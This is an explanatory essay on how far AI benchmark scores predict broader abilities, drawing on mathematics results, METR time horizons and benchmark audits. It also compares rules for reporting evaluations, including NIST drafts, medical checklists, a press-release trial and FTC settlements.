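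A common factor that correlates with model size or release date can still reflect real ability. In a group of children aged 5 to 15, reading and arithmetic scores would correlate strongly, mostly because older children really are better at both. But reading scores would be less useful for guessing which of two ten-year-olds is better at arithmetic. Similarly, the common factor is good evidence that a 2026 model will beat a 2024 model on an unfamiliar test, but weaker evidence about which of two models released in the same month will do better.

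Kearns proposes a statistical model that separates an AI model's size from its abilities. In it, size influences abilities, and abilities influence scores, with some allowance for measurement error. It predicted scores on new benchmarks better than methods based on scaling laws, which relate performance to size.

### When two tests of validity disagree

Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks are meant to represent paid work, including GDPval, which consists of professional tasks. Zhu checked in two ways whether these "economic" benchmarks measure anything the others miss.

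The structural test was whether they formed a factor of their own, and by the rule Zhu had fixed in advance, they didn't. The predictive test hid one economic benchmark at a time and tried to predict its scores from the other eleven. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation, while three factors explained 81%. The improvement was small but statistically significant, so the scores contain some information that a single number leaves out. (It reversed when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, but those methods were less accurate overall.)

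The two results are compatible because, with only 96 models, an extra factor has to be large to stand out from noise, while a small gain in prediction is easier to detect. Zhu recommends running both tests and stating which one a benchmark has passed.

The 77% matters more for judging what a score means beyond its test, because it shows that a model's average on other benchmarks largely predicts how it will compare with other models on one more. But those eleven benchmarks included the other economic ones, which made the prediction easier. Companies may also train their models for the whole set, which would raise all the scores together. And although the economic benchmarks represent paid work, none of Zhu's data came from people using the models in their jobs.

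### Can a ranking be right when the scores are wrong?

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning", according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026). In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, he argues that benchmarks drove progress despite their faults largely because they can rank models reliably even when their scores are unreliable. His clearest example is the replication of ImageNet, in which accuracy fell sharply on the new pictures but the ranking of the models hardly changed.

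This happens because many faults affect all models in roughly the same way. Harder pictures or wrong labels may lower every model's score by about ten points without changing which one is best. Zhu cites a similar result for an index built from benchmark scores and prices. Removing the benchmarks suspected of contamination left the models in almost the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.998. However, it moved the index by 0.49 log points a year, a factor of about 1.6.

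Rankings become less reliable when only some developers have prepared their models for the test. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt proposed in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025) that every model get the same practice on a benchmark before being tested. Rankings from different benchmarks then agreed much more closely. But the method compares models after practice, so it's less useful to someone who wants to use a model without further training. Outsiders also can't retrain most of the leading commercial models.

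A perfect ranking can help a hospital choose between two systems, but it can't show whether either is safe enough to use.

### From olympiad medals to the Riemann hypothesis

Mathematics is the strongest case of a narrow result that signaled a much broader ability. The International Mathematical Olympiad gives high-school students six problems over two days and requires full proofs. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six, enough for a gold medal. A year later, the news agency AFP reported that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, had announced perfect scores. NDTV reported that only seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores.

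In 2025 there were good reasons not to conclude that AI would soon do important research. Olympiad problems avoid university mathematics and have fairly short solutions that the organisers already know. A research problem may take years and require new theory, and nobody can be sure that a solution exists.

Research results followed soon afterwards. OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026. In October its models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. OpenAI's announcement, *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*, included a version of the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The result also settles, in every dimension, the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns how little room is needed to turn a needle. Human mathematicians had settled the three-dimensional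 case only the year before.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 20 November. The same day, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely connected to how prime numbers are distributed. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes his statement: "I believe I have, working with Claude, discovered a proof".

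The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it a day later. Volunteers confirmed that Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, states the hypothesis correctly, that the code compiles, and that the theorem it proves is exactly the one in Mathlib. They then ran several independent proof-checking programs, two of which have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof. This is far stronger evidence than a benchmark score because the theorem is itself the achievement, so nobody has to infer an ability from sample questions.

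### What did the olympiad scores predict?

The gold medals were good evidence that AI systems could write long, rigorous arguments about problems they hadn't seen before. Research mathematics needs that skill too, so the scores correctly suggested progress toward it. They also showed that developers had found training methods that worked on proofs, and those methods had room to improve.

The gold medals of 2025 correctly signalled where the field was going, but different systems produced the proofs of late 2026. The medals didn't show that the 2025 systems could already do such research, or when later ones would. The connection is also easier to see now that the proofs exist. GPT-4's bar exam score looked promising too, and medical exam scores turned out to be a poor guide to how well models helped the public.

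Olympiad scores also stop distinguishing between systems once those systems get full marks. A system that can barely solve the six problems would get the same score as one that could also prove a conjecture that had been open for decades.

The research results also differed in how much human help they involved. According to a comparison by the journalist Konstantin Kakaes, summarised in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), Alpöge spent months guiding Claude on the Riemann hypothesis, while most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt. OpenAI's results are therefore better evidence of what a model can do with little guidance, and the Riemann proof better shows what an expert and a model can do together.

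The olympiad scores were least informative about the ability to explain a proof. An olympiad proof has to be readable because human markers grade it. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a written version of the Riemann proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". According to Torres, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that extracting the proof's ideas will take years.

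Twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, had raised this concern in September in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories, including Terence Tao, accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected to companies treating famous problems as benchmarks, because solving one is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding. The proxy used to work well because a human who proves a great theorem usually understands why it is true and can teach others, but it works less well when the proof is 17 million lines of code.

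Their statement criticizes what companies aim for, and quoting it as evidence that AI can't do mathematics would misuse it. A proof that nobody yet understands is also very valuable, because mathematicians now know that the Riemann hypothesis is true and can study a complete argument instead of searching for one.

### Rapid gains that are harder to measure

Computers can check proofs and run programs, so developers can train models on these tasks with reliable feedback. Epoch AI found that several measures of AI progress clearly accelerated around 2024, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

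METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures of AI progress, makes it possible to look at this more closely. METR has skilled people do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then estimates how a model's chance of success falls as the tasks get longer:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b),

where t is the time a person needs and b describes how quickly success falls off. The time horizon h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. It doesn't measure how long a model can work by itself, since models usually finish such tasks much faster than people do. It also comes with a wide margin of error. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR (2026) estimated a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

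By June 2026, METR was running out of sufficiently hard tasks. It tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and reported that these couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's ability (METR, 2026). On a more open-ended research task, however, the model made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on.

In November, METR published an update with longer and more open-ended tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). The full title also says that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and this time horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. At that rate, it would grow about tenfold in a year.

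The models did much worse on tasks that required judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results matter because choosing what to study is a large part of research. But they come from a few kinds of task, and METR's staff were judging work in their own speciality, where their standards are presumably high.

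Statistical checks of the time horizon broadly fit Hardt's view that comparisons are more reliable than absolute levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3.

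A steady doubling of time horizons also needn't mean steady progress. Fithian (2026) found in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to five hours. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose more regularly with task length, so this uneven difficulty affects the early part of the trend more than recent gains.

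Horizons on ordinary work seem to be much shorter. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the benchmark-based horizon was 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Part of this gap may come from Naam's conversion of a different index into METR's units. Still, a gap this large is a good reason not to assume that "a week's work" means any week of any job.

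### The danger of claiming too little

In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, the researcher Samuel Bowman warned in 2022 that his field had begun to overcorrect for hype. He argued that researchers often described the failures of language models in ways that made the best systems look weaker than they were. He gave the example of the SQuAD experiment with distracting sentences, which people still cited as if it described current systems long after better ones had appeared. He thought such claims would make researchers less credible when they warned about real harms, and leave society less prepared for more capable AI.

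Forecasts can also underestimate AI capabilities. In January 2026, Cotra guessed that the longest time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, up from about five for the previous leader. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was imprecise, ranging from 5.3 to 66 hours, but the working week reported in November suggests that Cotra was right to revise the forecast.

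James Fodor made the opposing case in *Line Goes Up?* (2025). He argued that benchmarks have built-in limits that make them unsuitable for measuring general cognitive ability, and that adversarial tests had shown that language models lack robust skill at many language and reasoning tasks. The adversarial tests matter more to this argument because they are direct evidence of failure, which a faulty benchmark alone can't provide.

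To see why, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has some ability. On a sound test, a model with the ability passes 90% of the time and a model without it passes 10% of the time, so a pass raises the estimate to 90%. Now suppose the answers had leaked, so that even a model without the ability would pass 80% of the time. The estimate becomes

(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%.

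Discovering the leak removes almost all of the evidence from the pass, so the estimate returns to about where it started rather than falling to 10%. Showing that the ability is missing requires the model to fail a fair test despite a proper attempt to get its best performance, and even then the result applies only to that model.

Landgrebe and Smith (2026) make a much stronger claim than Fodor, arguing in *Why machines will still not rule the world* that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They argue that people and their surroundings are complex systems whose behaviour never settles into a stable pattern that a model could learn. Part of their argument concerns "non-ergodic" processes, in which an average over many cases can differ from what happens in any one case over time. For example, a bet that multiplies a gambler's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability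 gains 5% per round on average. But one win and one loss leave the gambler with 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of the original sum, so someone who keeps playing will almost certainly lose nearly everything.

Machine learning normally assumes that future data will resemble the training data. Landgrebe and Smith are right that good test results don't guarantee success when that assumption fails, but success is still possible. People also learn from a past that differs from the future, and they often cope. A system could do a great deal of useful work without reproducing everything a human brain does.

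They then use faults in benchmarks to dismiss evidence of progress. They cite OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, but the most common fault it found was tests rejecting working code, which makes scores too low. They also cite the low first scores on SWE-bench Pro, about 23%, while acknowledging that its tasks were harder. But the best score had passed 80% months before their paper, and any faults in that benchmark that cast doubt on the later score also cast doubt on the first ones.

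They are more careful about contamination, and correctly write that it weakens the inference from a score to an ability. They also accept that language models are very effective in software engineering if people review the output carefully. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that faulty benchmarks are a poor reason to doubt that AI can reason about hard mathematical problems, because nobody could have memorised a proof that didn't exist. It doesn't refute their claim about general intelligence, because most of life lacks the fixed rules of mathematics.

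### When have narrow results carried over?

Narrow results have carried over best when the wider task used the same skill and offered similar feedback. Olympiad problems and research problems both require proofs, and a computer can check a formal proof of either kind. Similarly, self-play carried over from Go to chess because the rules of both games determine who has won. Medical exams are less like the wider task because they leave out the conversation with the patient.

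Like AlphaGo's wins, the olympiad medals were better evidence about training methods than about any one trained system, so they were useful mainly for forecasting the next few years. A hospital deciding which product to install this month needs evidence about that product.

Comparisons between models have held up better than absolute scores. A model that clearly beats another on several dissimilar benchmarks will probably beat it on the next one, particularly if the models are a year or more apart. Zhu's predictive test hid scores that already existed, so the evidence would be even stronger if researchers predicted models' results on a new task before testing them. Such predictions are harder to make about judgment, partly because people first have to agree on what good judgment looks like.

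## What should an evaluation report state, and do reporting rules work?

To judge whether a result is likely to carry over to other tasks, readers need to know what the researchers tested, who was in the comparison group and what conditions both sides worked under. Benchmark papers often leave some of this out.

### What 445 benchmark papers left out

In *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues audited language-model benchmarks from six leading conferences up to 2024. A keyword search of 46,114 papers found 2,189 candidates. A language model narrowed these to 522, and 29 experts selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The experts recorded how each benchmark's makers defined the ability they wanted to measure, chose tasks, scored answers and supported their conclusions.

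| What the benchmark's makers did | Share of benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Defined the ability they meant to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave a definition that is widely agreed | about 41% |
| Offered evidence that the benchmark measures that ability | 53.4% |
| Compared the results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
| Used margins of error or statistical tests to compare results | 16.0% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |

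The 41% comes from multiplying the first figure by 52.2%, the share of definitions that were widely agreed. All the percentages are approximate, because two experts reviewing the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The audit also does not cover benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues audited what benchmark papers reported, but didn't test whether the benchmarks predict anything outside themselves. A benchmark can be sound even if its makers never explain why, so the audit doesn't establish the claim in their web summary, *Measuring what matters* (2025), that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters".

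Bean and colleagues turned their findings into an eight-part checklist. Benchmark makers should define the ability, test only that ability, choose representative tasks, acknowledge the limits of any reused data, prepare for contamination, compare models statistically, analyse errors, and justify their claim about what the test measures. It is easy to choose unrepresentative tasks. AIME, a mathematics contest, bans calculators, so its organisers choose numbers that keep the arithmetic simple. A high AIME score is therefore weak evidence about arithmetic with large numbers, on which language models are less accurate.

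Bean and colleagues tried the checklist on GSM8K, a popular set of grade-school mathematics problems. Its makers had written new questions, used a large sample and run the models several times. But they hadn't analysed the errors or kept some questions secret, and models later did much worse on new questions of the same kind, probably because of contamination. Bean and colleagues consider GSM8K generally valid for grade-school mathematics, but want more clarity when people cite its results as evidence of "logical reasoning".

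### Describing the human baseline

In 2025, Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed 115 human baselines and published a separate checklist for them. They recommend first deciding whom the baseline should represent, such as experts or the general public, and then recruiting enough of those people for a useful margin of error. People and models should get the same questions, with comparable instructions and tools. Researchers should also describe how they recruited, paid, trained and checked the participants.

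In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details can matter. They reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of questions about images. Of these, 52 gave no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score but not the number of people tested. Only one mentioned a time limit.

Kang and colleagues then put 960 questions from ten benchmarks to people under four conditions. Participants saw each image for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they read the question either only after the image or both before and after it. The researchers reduced every question to two answers to make the benchmarks comparable. People who saw the image for 80 milliseconds and read the question only afterward were right 66.9% of the time. Those who also read the question beforehand and had unlimited time were right 81.0% of the time. Of the 20 models in the study, 13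 beat the first score, but only six beat the second.

Kang and colleagues recommend the second condition as the standard because it is closest to how models take the test. It can still be unfair to people, because participants couldn't zoom in. On V*, a benchmark that depends on small details in large images, participants scored 60.6% in this condition, compared with the human score of 98.95% reported in the original paper. The two studies used different questions and answer formats, so they aren't strictly comparable, but a gap this large suggests that the screen contributed to the low score.

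### Rewriting an inflated claim

Suppose a company's model answered 75% of these 960 questions correctly, and the company announced that its AI "sees better than people". That claim would be true only in the glimpse condition. A better announcement would include the following details.

| Detail | In this example |
|---|---|
| Task | Choosing between two answers to a question about a still image |
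| Sample | 960 questions, 96 from each of ten benchmarks |
| Comparison group | 100 people recruited online |
| Conditions | An 80-millisecond glimpse before the question, or the question first and unlimited viewing without zoom |
| Uncertainty | 2.7 percentage points either way |
| Untested uses | Video, medical scans and any practical job |

The margin of error for a score p on n questions is roughly

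1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n) = 1.96 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 960) ≈ 0.027.

The company could then write:

*Our model correctly answered 75% of 960 two-choice questions about still images, with a margin of error of 2.7 points. People recruited online averaged 67% when they glimpsed each image before reading the question. They averaged 81% when they read the question first and took their time, though they couldn't zoom in. We haven't tested the model on video, medical scans or practical work.*

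A headline could be as short as "AI beats people who only glimpse a picture".

A headline about the same study could also mislead in the other direction, such as "Most AI still can't see as well as people". The 20 models included several small and old ones, and six models beat people in the easier condition, including recent ones from Google and OpenAI (Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-6 Luna).

### Government guidance and audit trails

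In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, released an initial public draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (AI 800-2). The draft gives general, voluntary advice on choosing a benchmark, running it and reporting the results. NIST took comments until the end of March.

*NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026) reports that NIST wants evaluators to state whether a benchmark measures an ability directly or only stands in for it, give margins of error, and avoid claims that go beyond the test's scope. NIST considers the choice of whether to allow internet access especially important, because a model that can search the web may find the answers. A companion NIST document, AI 800-3, uses results from 22 language models to demonstrate a statistical method that often gives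 more precise margins of error.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) supports the advice on qualified claims but asks for more attention to reliability. Its researchers had tested 14 models, running each task five times. Suppose two AI agents each succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails the same tasks, a company can give those tasks to people, but it can't plan around the other's mistakes if that agent fails different tasks on each run. The researchers also want evaluators to specify in their claims whether a person will check the work, since 90% accuracy may be good enough for making suggestions but not for acting alone.

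In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed *Best Practice* (2026), guidance that builds on the NIST draft. The network consists of government institutes from ten members, including Britain, Japan and the European Union. *Best Practice* advises evaluators to define an ability precisely, because the definition limits what they can later claim. It also warns that poor prompting can make a model look weaker than it is. But it does not cover the interpretation of results, where much claim inflation happens.

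Ganhotra proposes a stricter rule for coding benchmarks, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Under this rule, anyone who publishes a score should also disclose the checks done on the benchmark, anything removed from it, the unstated requirements in its tests and any steps taken to deal with leaked answers. If part of the benchmark is cleaner than the rest, they should also report a separate score for that part.

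SWE-bench Pro gives a good reason to report the second score. The best model solved about 587 of its 731 public tasks, and engineers judged 249 of the tasks broken. Without a verdict on each task, an outsider can tell only that the model solved between 338 and 482 of the 482 sound tasks, or 70% to 100%.

Ganhotra would apply the rule to companies' private benchmarks too. In its GPT-5.5 announcement, OpenAI reported that the model scored 73.1% on an internal coding test, compared with 68.5% for its predecessor, but said nothing about how it built or checked the test.

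In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) present a more detailed standard for tests of whether AI could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. They ask developers to state which results would rule a dangerous ability in or out, and what evidence would prove their conclusion wrong. This guards against both exaggeration and understatement. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) similarly includes a plan that evaluators write before the test, which would make it harder to pick the most flattering analysis afterwards. It also covers pilots and contamination checks.

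*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three companies' reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three companies included several of the recommended details, but many details appeared inconsistently and a few appeared in none of the reports. The reports were published before STREAM, so the comparison is a useful baseline for judging later reports but doesn't show that companies ignored the standard.

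### What happened in medicine

Medical researchers have had CONSORT, a checklist for reporting randomised trials, since 1996. They now also have several reporting guidelines for AI, each for a different kind of study.

| Guideline | Kind of study | Some of what researchers should report |
|---|---|---|
| CONSORT-AI (2020) | Randomised trials of AI tools | The software's version, the skills its users need, how it handles poor inputs, and its errors |
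| DECIDE-AI (2022) | Early, small studies in real care | How staff used the tool, safety problems, and changes made during the study |
| TRIPOD+AI (2024) | Models that predict a diagnosis or outcome | Where the data came from, how researchers built and tested the model, and how they dealt with fairness |
| STARD-AI (2025) | Studies of diagnostic accuracy | How researchers chose and divided the data, and how they decided the right answers |

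Such details can decide whether a tool is usable, as the rejected photographs in the Thai eye clinics showed.

Compliance varies widely. In *Nature Communications* in 2024, Martindale and colleagues checked 65 randomised trials of AI against CONSORT-AI and found that the median trial reported 90% of the items. But only ten of the trials mentioned using the guideline, and only three of the 52 journals that published them endorsed or required it, so researchers may have reported most of the items even without it. They often left out details such as the software version and whether others could access the software, both of which matter to anyone checking the result.

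An earlier review, by Plana and colleagues in 2022, looked at 41 trials of machine learning and found that none fully met the CONSORT-AI standard. In 38 of them, the researchers hadn't analysed the system's errors. Many of the trials were older than the standard, so the review mainly describes how trials were reported without it.

Studies of prediction models did much worse. Also in 2022, Andaur Navarro and colleagues reviewed 152 of these studies that used machine learning and found that the median study reported 39% of the items in the original 2015 version of TRIPOD. That version had been available for years, so publishing a checklist isn't enough to get people to follow it.

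It is harder to tell whether the checklists caused any improvement. In a 2012 Cochrane review covering more than 16,000 trials, Turner and colleagues found that journals that endorsed CONSORT did better on 25 of 27 measures of complete reporting, though only five of the differences were statistically significant. Endorsement was not randomly assigned, so the differences may arise because good journals both endorse checklists and attract careful authors. For diagnostic studies, Korevaar and colleagues estimated in 2014 that researchers reported about 1.4 more of the 25 items on the original STARD checklist after its publication than before. These results suggest a modest benefit.

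### A randomised trial of press releases

*Claims of causality in health news* (Adams, Challenger and colleagues, 2019) provides more direct evidence about wording outside research papers. It reports a randomised trial with 312 press releases from nine British press offices. The offices sent their drafts to the researchers, who randomly assigned each to one of four groups.

In one group of press releases, the researchers suggested matching the headline and main claims to the evidence. If a study had only observed that wine drinkers had more cancer, the release should say that wine "may" increase the risk. Releases about experiments could keep stronger wording. In the second group, they suggested adding a sentence on whether the study could show cause and effect. The third group got both suggestions, and the fourth got only an irrelevant change, such as replacing "beverage" with "drink". Press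 officers were free to refuse. Two researchers who didn't know which group each release was in then coded the 2,257 news stories that followed.

| In the news | Random groups: without and with the suggestion | Actual releases: without and with the wording |
|---|---|---|
| Headline matched the evidence | 52% and 56% | 32% and 60% |
| Main claim matched the evidence | 60% and 62% | 39% and 67% |
| Story stated whether the study could show a cause | 10% and 15% | under 1% and 20% |

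Only the comparison between randomly assigned groups can show what the suggestions caused. Of the three differences between those groups, only the four-point improvement in headlines was statistically significant. That improvement came mostly from the group that received both suggestions, where 62% of headlines matched the evidence, but the trial was too small to study combinations properly.

The effect was probably small because the press releases journalists received hardly differed between groups. Among releases about observational studies, 76% of headlines were suitably cautious in the groups that received suggestions for headlines and claims, compared with 70% in the others. Press officers had already become more cautious before the researchers suggested anything, and they accepted only 41% of the proposed headline changes.

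The last column shows much larger differences, but the groups it compares are no longer random. A press office that writes carefully may also deal with more careful journalists. Still, almost no story explained whether a study could show cause and effect unless the press release did, so journalists probably took the explanation from the release.

Press officers often worry that caution will reduce their coverage. In the trial, 55% of releases got into the news whether or not the researchers had suggested more accurate claims. Given the margin of error, the suggestions could have moderately reduced coverage, to about 46%, or raised it to about 61%. Releases that contained the explanation of cause and effect got more coverage than the others, at 66% compared with 52%, though that comparison wasn't random either.

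This is the strongest evidence that a change in wording can carry over into news coverage, and it fits the fall in exaggerated releases that Bratton and colleagues found after the 2014 study. But these were health press offices that had volunteered to take part. An AI company announcing its own product has more to gain from a bold claim. Adding "may" also wouldn't fix most AI headlines, because their error is to name too broad a task or leave out the comparison group.

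### When regulators step in

American companies need evidence for what they advertise, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has applied this rule to AI. In September 2024, it brought a case against DoNotPay, which had promoted its subscription service as "the world's first robot lawyer". According to the FTC, the company had never tested whether the service performed at the level of a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence.

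Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate. In April 2025, the FTC alleged that the tool had been developed for academic writing and was only 53% accurate in an independent test on general text. If half the texts in that test were AI-written, 53% would be barely better than guessing. The tool might still have worked well on academic writing, but according to the FTC, Workado advertised a result for one kind of text as if it applied to all kinds. The settlement requires Workado to have reliable evidence for any future accuracy claims.

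Texas reached a settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software summarises patients' records for hospitals. Pieces had advertised a "severe hallucination rate", or rate of serious invented statements, of less than 1 in 100,000. The state's attorney general said the figure was probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no fine, but agreed to explain how it calculates such figures or have an independent auditor check them.

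Confirming a very low error rate requires a very large test. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n summaries is (1 − r)ⁿ. For r = 1/100,000, that chance falls below 5% only when n reaches about 300,000. A company would therefore need to check about 300,000 summaries and find no severe errors to be 95% confident that the rate was as low as Pieces advertised.

These cases changed what three companies may say, but it isn't known whether they made other companies more careful. Regulators also tend to act after customers have bought the product, and they can police a specific promise about a product more easily than a vague statement that AI is approaching human intelligence.

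### Objections to reporting rules

Some critics expect people to treat checklists as a formality. In August 2026, NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, on assessing AI's effects in real use. An article in Corporate Compliance Insights warns that companies may make passing under the framework their goal, although a system can pass a test that doesn't address its intended use. The risk is real, and TRIPOD's record suggests that many people won't even complete the checklist. It helps to require content that readers can judge for themselves. McCaslin and colleagues want reports to include an example question and answer, and Bean and colleagues want a written reason for every item that authors skip.

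The objection that reporting rules take too much time or money is stronger for some rules than for others. Stating how many people took a test, or how long they had, takes almost no effort. A new human baseline can also be cheap. At the pay and pace of the SQuAD reading test, 1,600 answers would cost about $100. But at the pace of the doctors in Microsoft's diagnostic study, one doctor would need about 61 hours to complete all 304 cases, and a good baseline needs many doctors. Small evaluators may reasonably skip such a baseline if they don't compare their results with human performance.

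Companies also have commercial reasons to keep reports vague. McCaslin and colleagues note that developers often write reports on tight release schedules, which makes mistakes more likely. Disclosure alone may not change what companies emphasise. Ganhotra points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have both added notes about possible memorisation to their coding scores but still publish the scores. Buyers have more influence, since they can refuse to consider a score without an audit trail. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that a company with a good reason for secrecy, such as keeping dangerous details from criminals, show the withheld information to an independent body, which can then publish a statement.

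A thorough audit may be out of date within months if the benchmark falls out of favour as quickly as SWE-bench Pro did. Dates and version numbers at least let readers recognise an old result. Secret questions stay useful for longer, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a NIST programme that tests models on data they can't have seen. But secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to find faulty questions. To reduce this problem, evaluators could let independent experts inspect the questions, and could publish the questions after retiring the test.

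Reporting rules don't bind the journalists, authors and salespeople who repeat a result. The Box Commons' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) asks NIST to recognise that people without technical training also use these results, and mentions insurance underwriting as an example. Researchers can't control these readers, but they can write the short summary of a result themselves. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it did better on tests somebody built, an explanation short enough that a journalist could fit it into one sentence.

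### Which rules deserve priority?

The proposals address different distortions, and very few have been tested as rules. The table ranks them mainly by the evidence that they change what people write, then by the evidence that the distortion each one addresses matters.

| Rank | Proposal | Distortion it addresses | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Match the announcement's wording to the result and include the main caveat | Conditions dropped in retelling | A randomised trial with a small effect on headlines, and larger correlations |
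| 2 | Have journals require a checklist | Missing details of many kinds | Modest improvements in non-random comparisons from medicine |
| 3 | Require evidence for advertising, with penalties | Unsupported claims about products and jobs | Settlements that bind three companies, with unknown effects on others |
| 4 | Describe the human baseline and match its conditions | Weak or mismatched comparison groups | An experiment in which viewing conditions changed the verdict for seven of 20 models |
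| 5 | Publish an audit trail and a score on the sound tasks | Contamination and faulty tests | Audits that found many broken tasks, but no test of the rule |
| 6 | Give margins of error and the number of versions tried | Luck and selection of the best score | Well-understood statistics, but no test of the rule |
| 7 | Justify the link between the test and the ability | The name of a test taken for the ability | Mostly argument, plus the audit of 445 benchmarks |

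Rules four to six are close in importance, though someone choosing between two coding models with similar scores should probably care most about the margins of error. These rules are also easy to check, because readers only need to see whether a report includes the number of participants, the audit results and the margins of error.

Requiring reports to justify the link between test and ability comes last because the evidence for the rule is weak, although the problem is not minor. This rule is the only proposal that directly addresses the jump from a "reading" or "reasoning" score to a claim about the ability itself. But a company can write a plausible explanation of why its test measures reasoning, and readers can't easily tell whether the explanation is right without results from other tasks.
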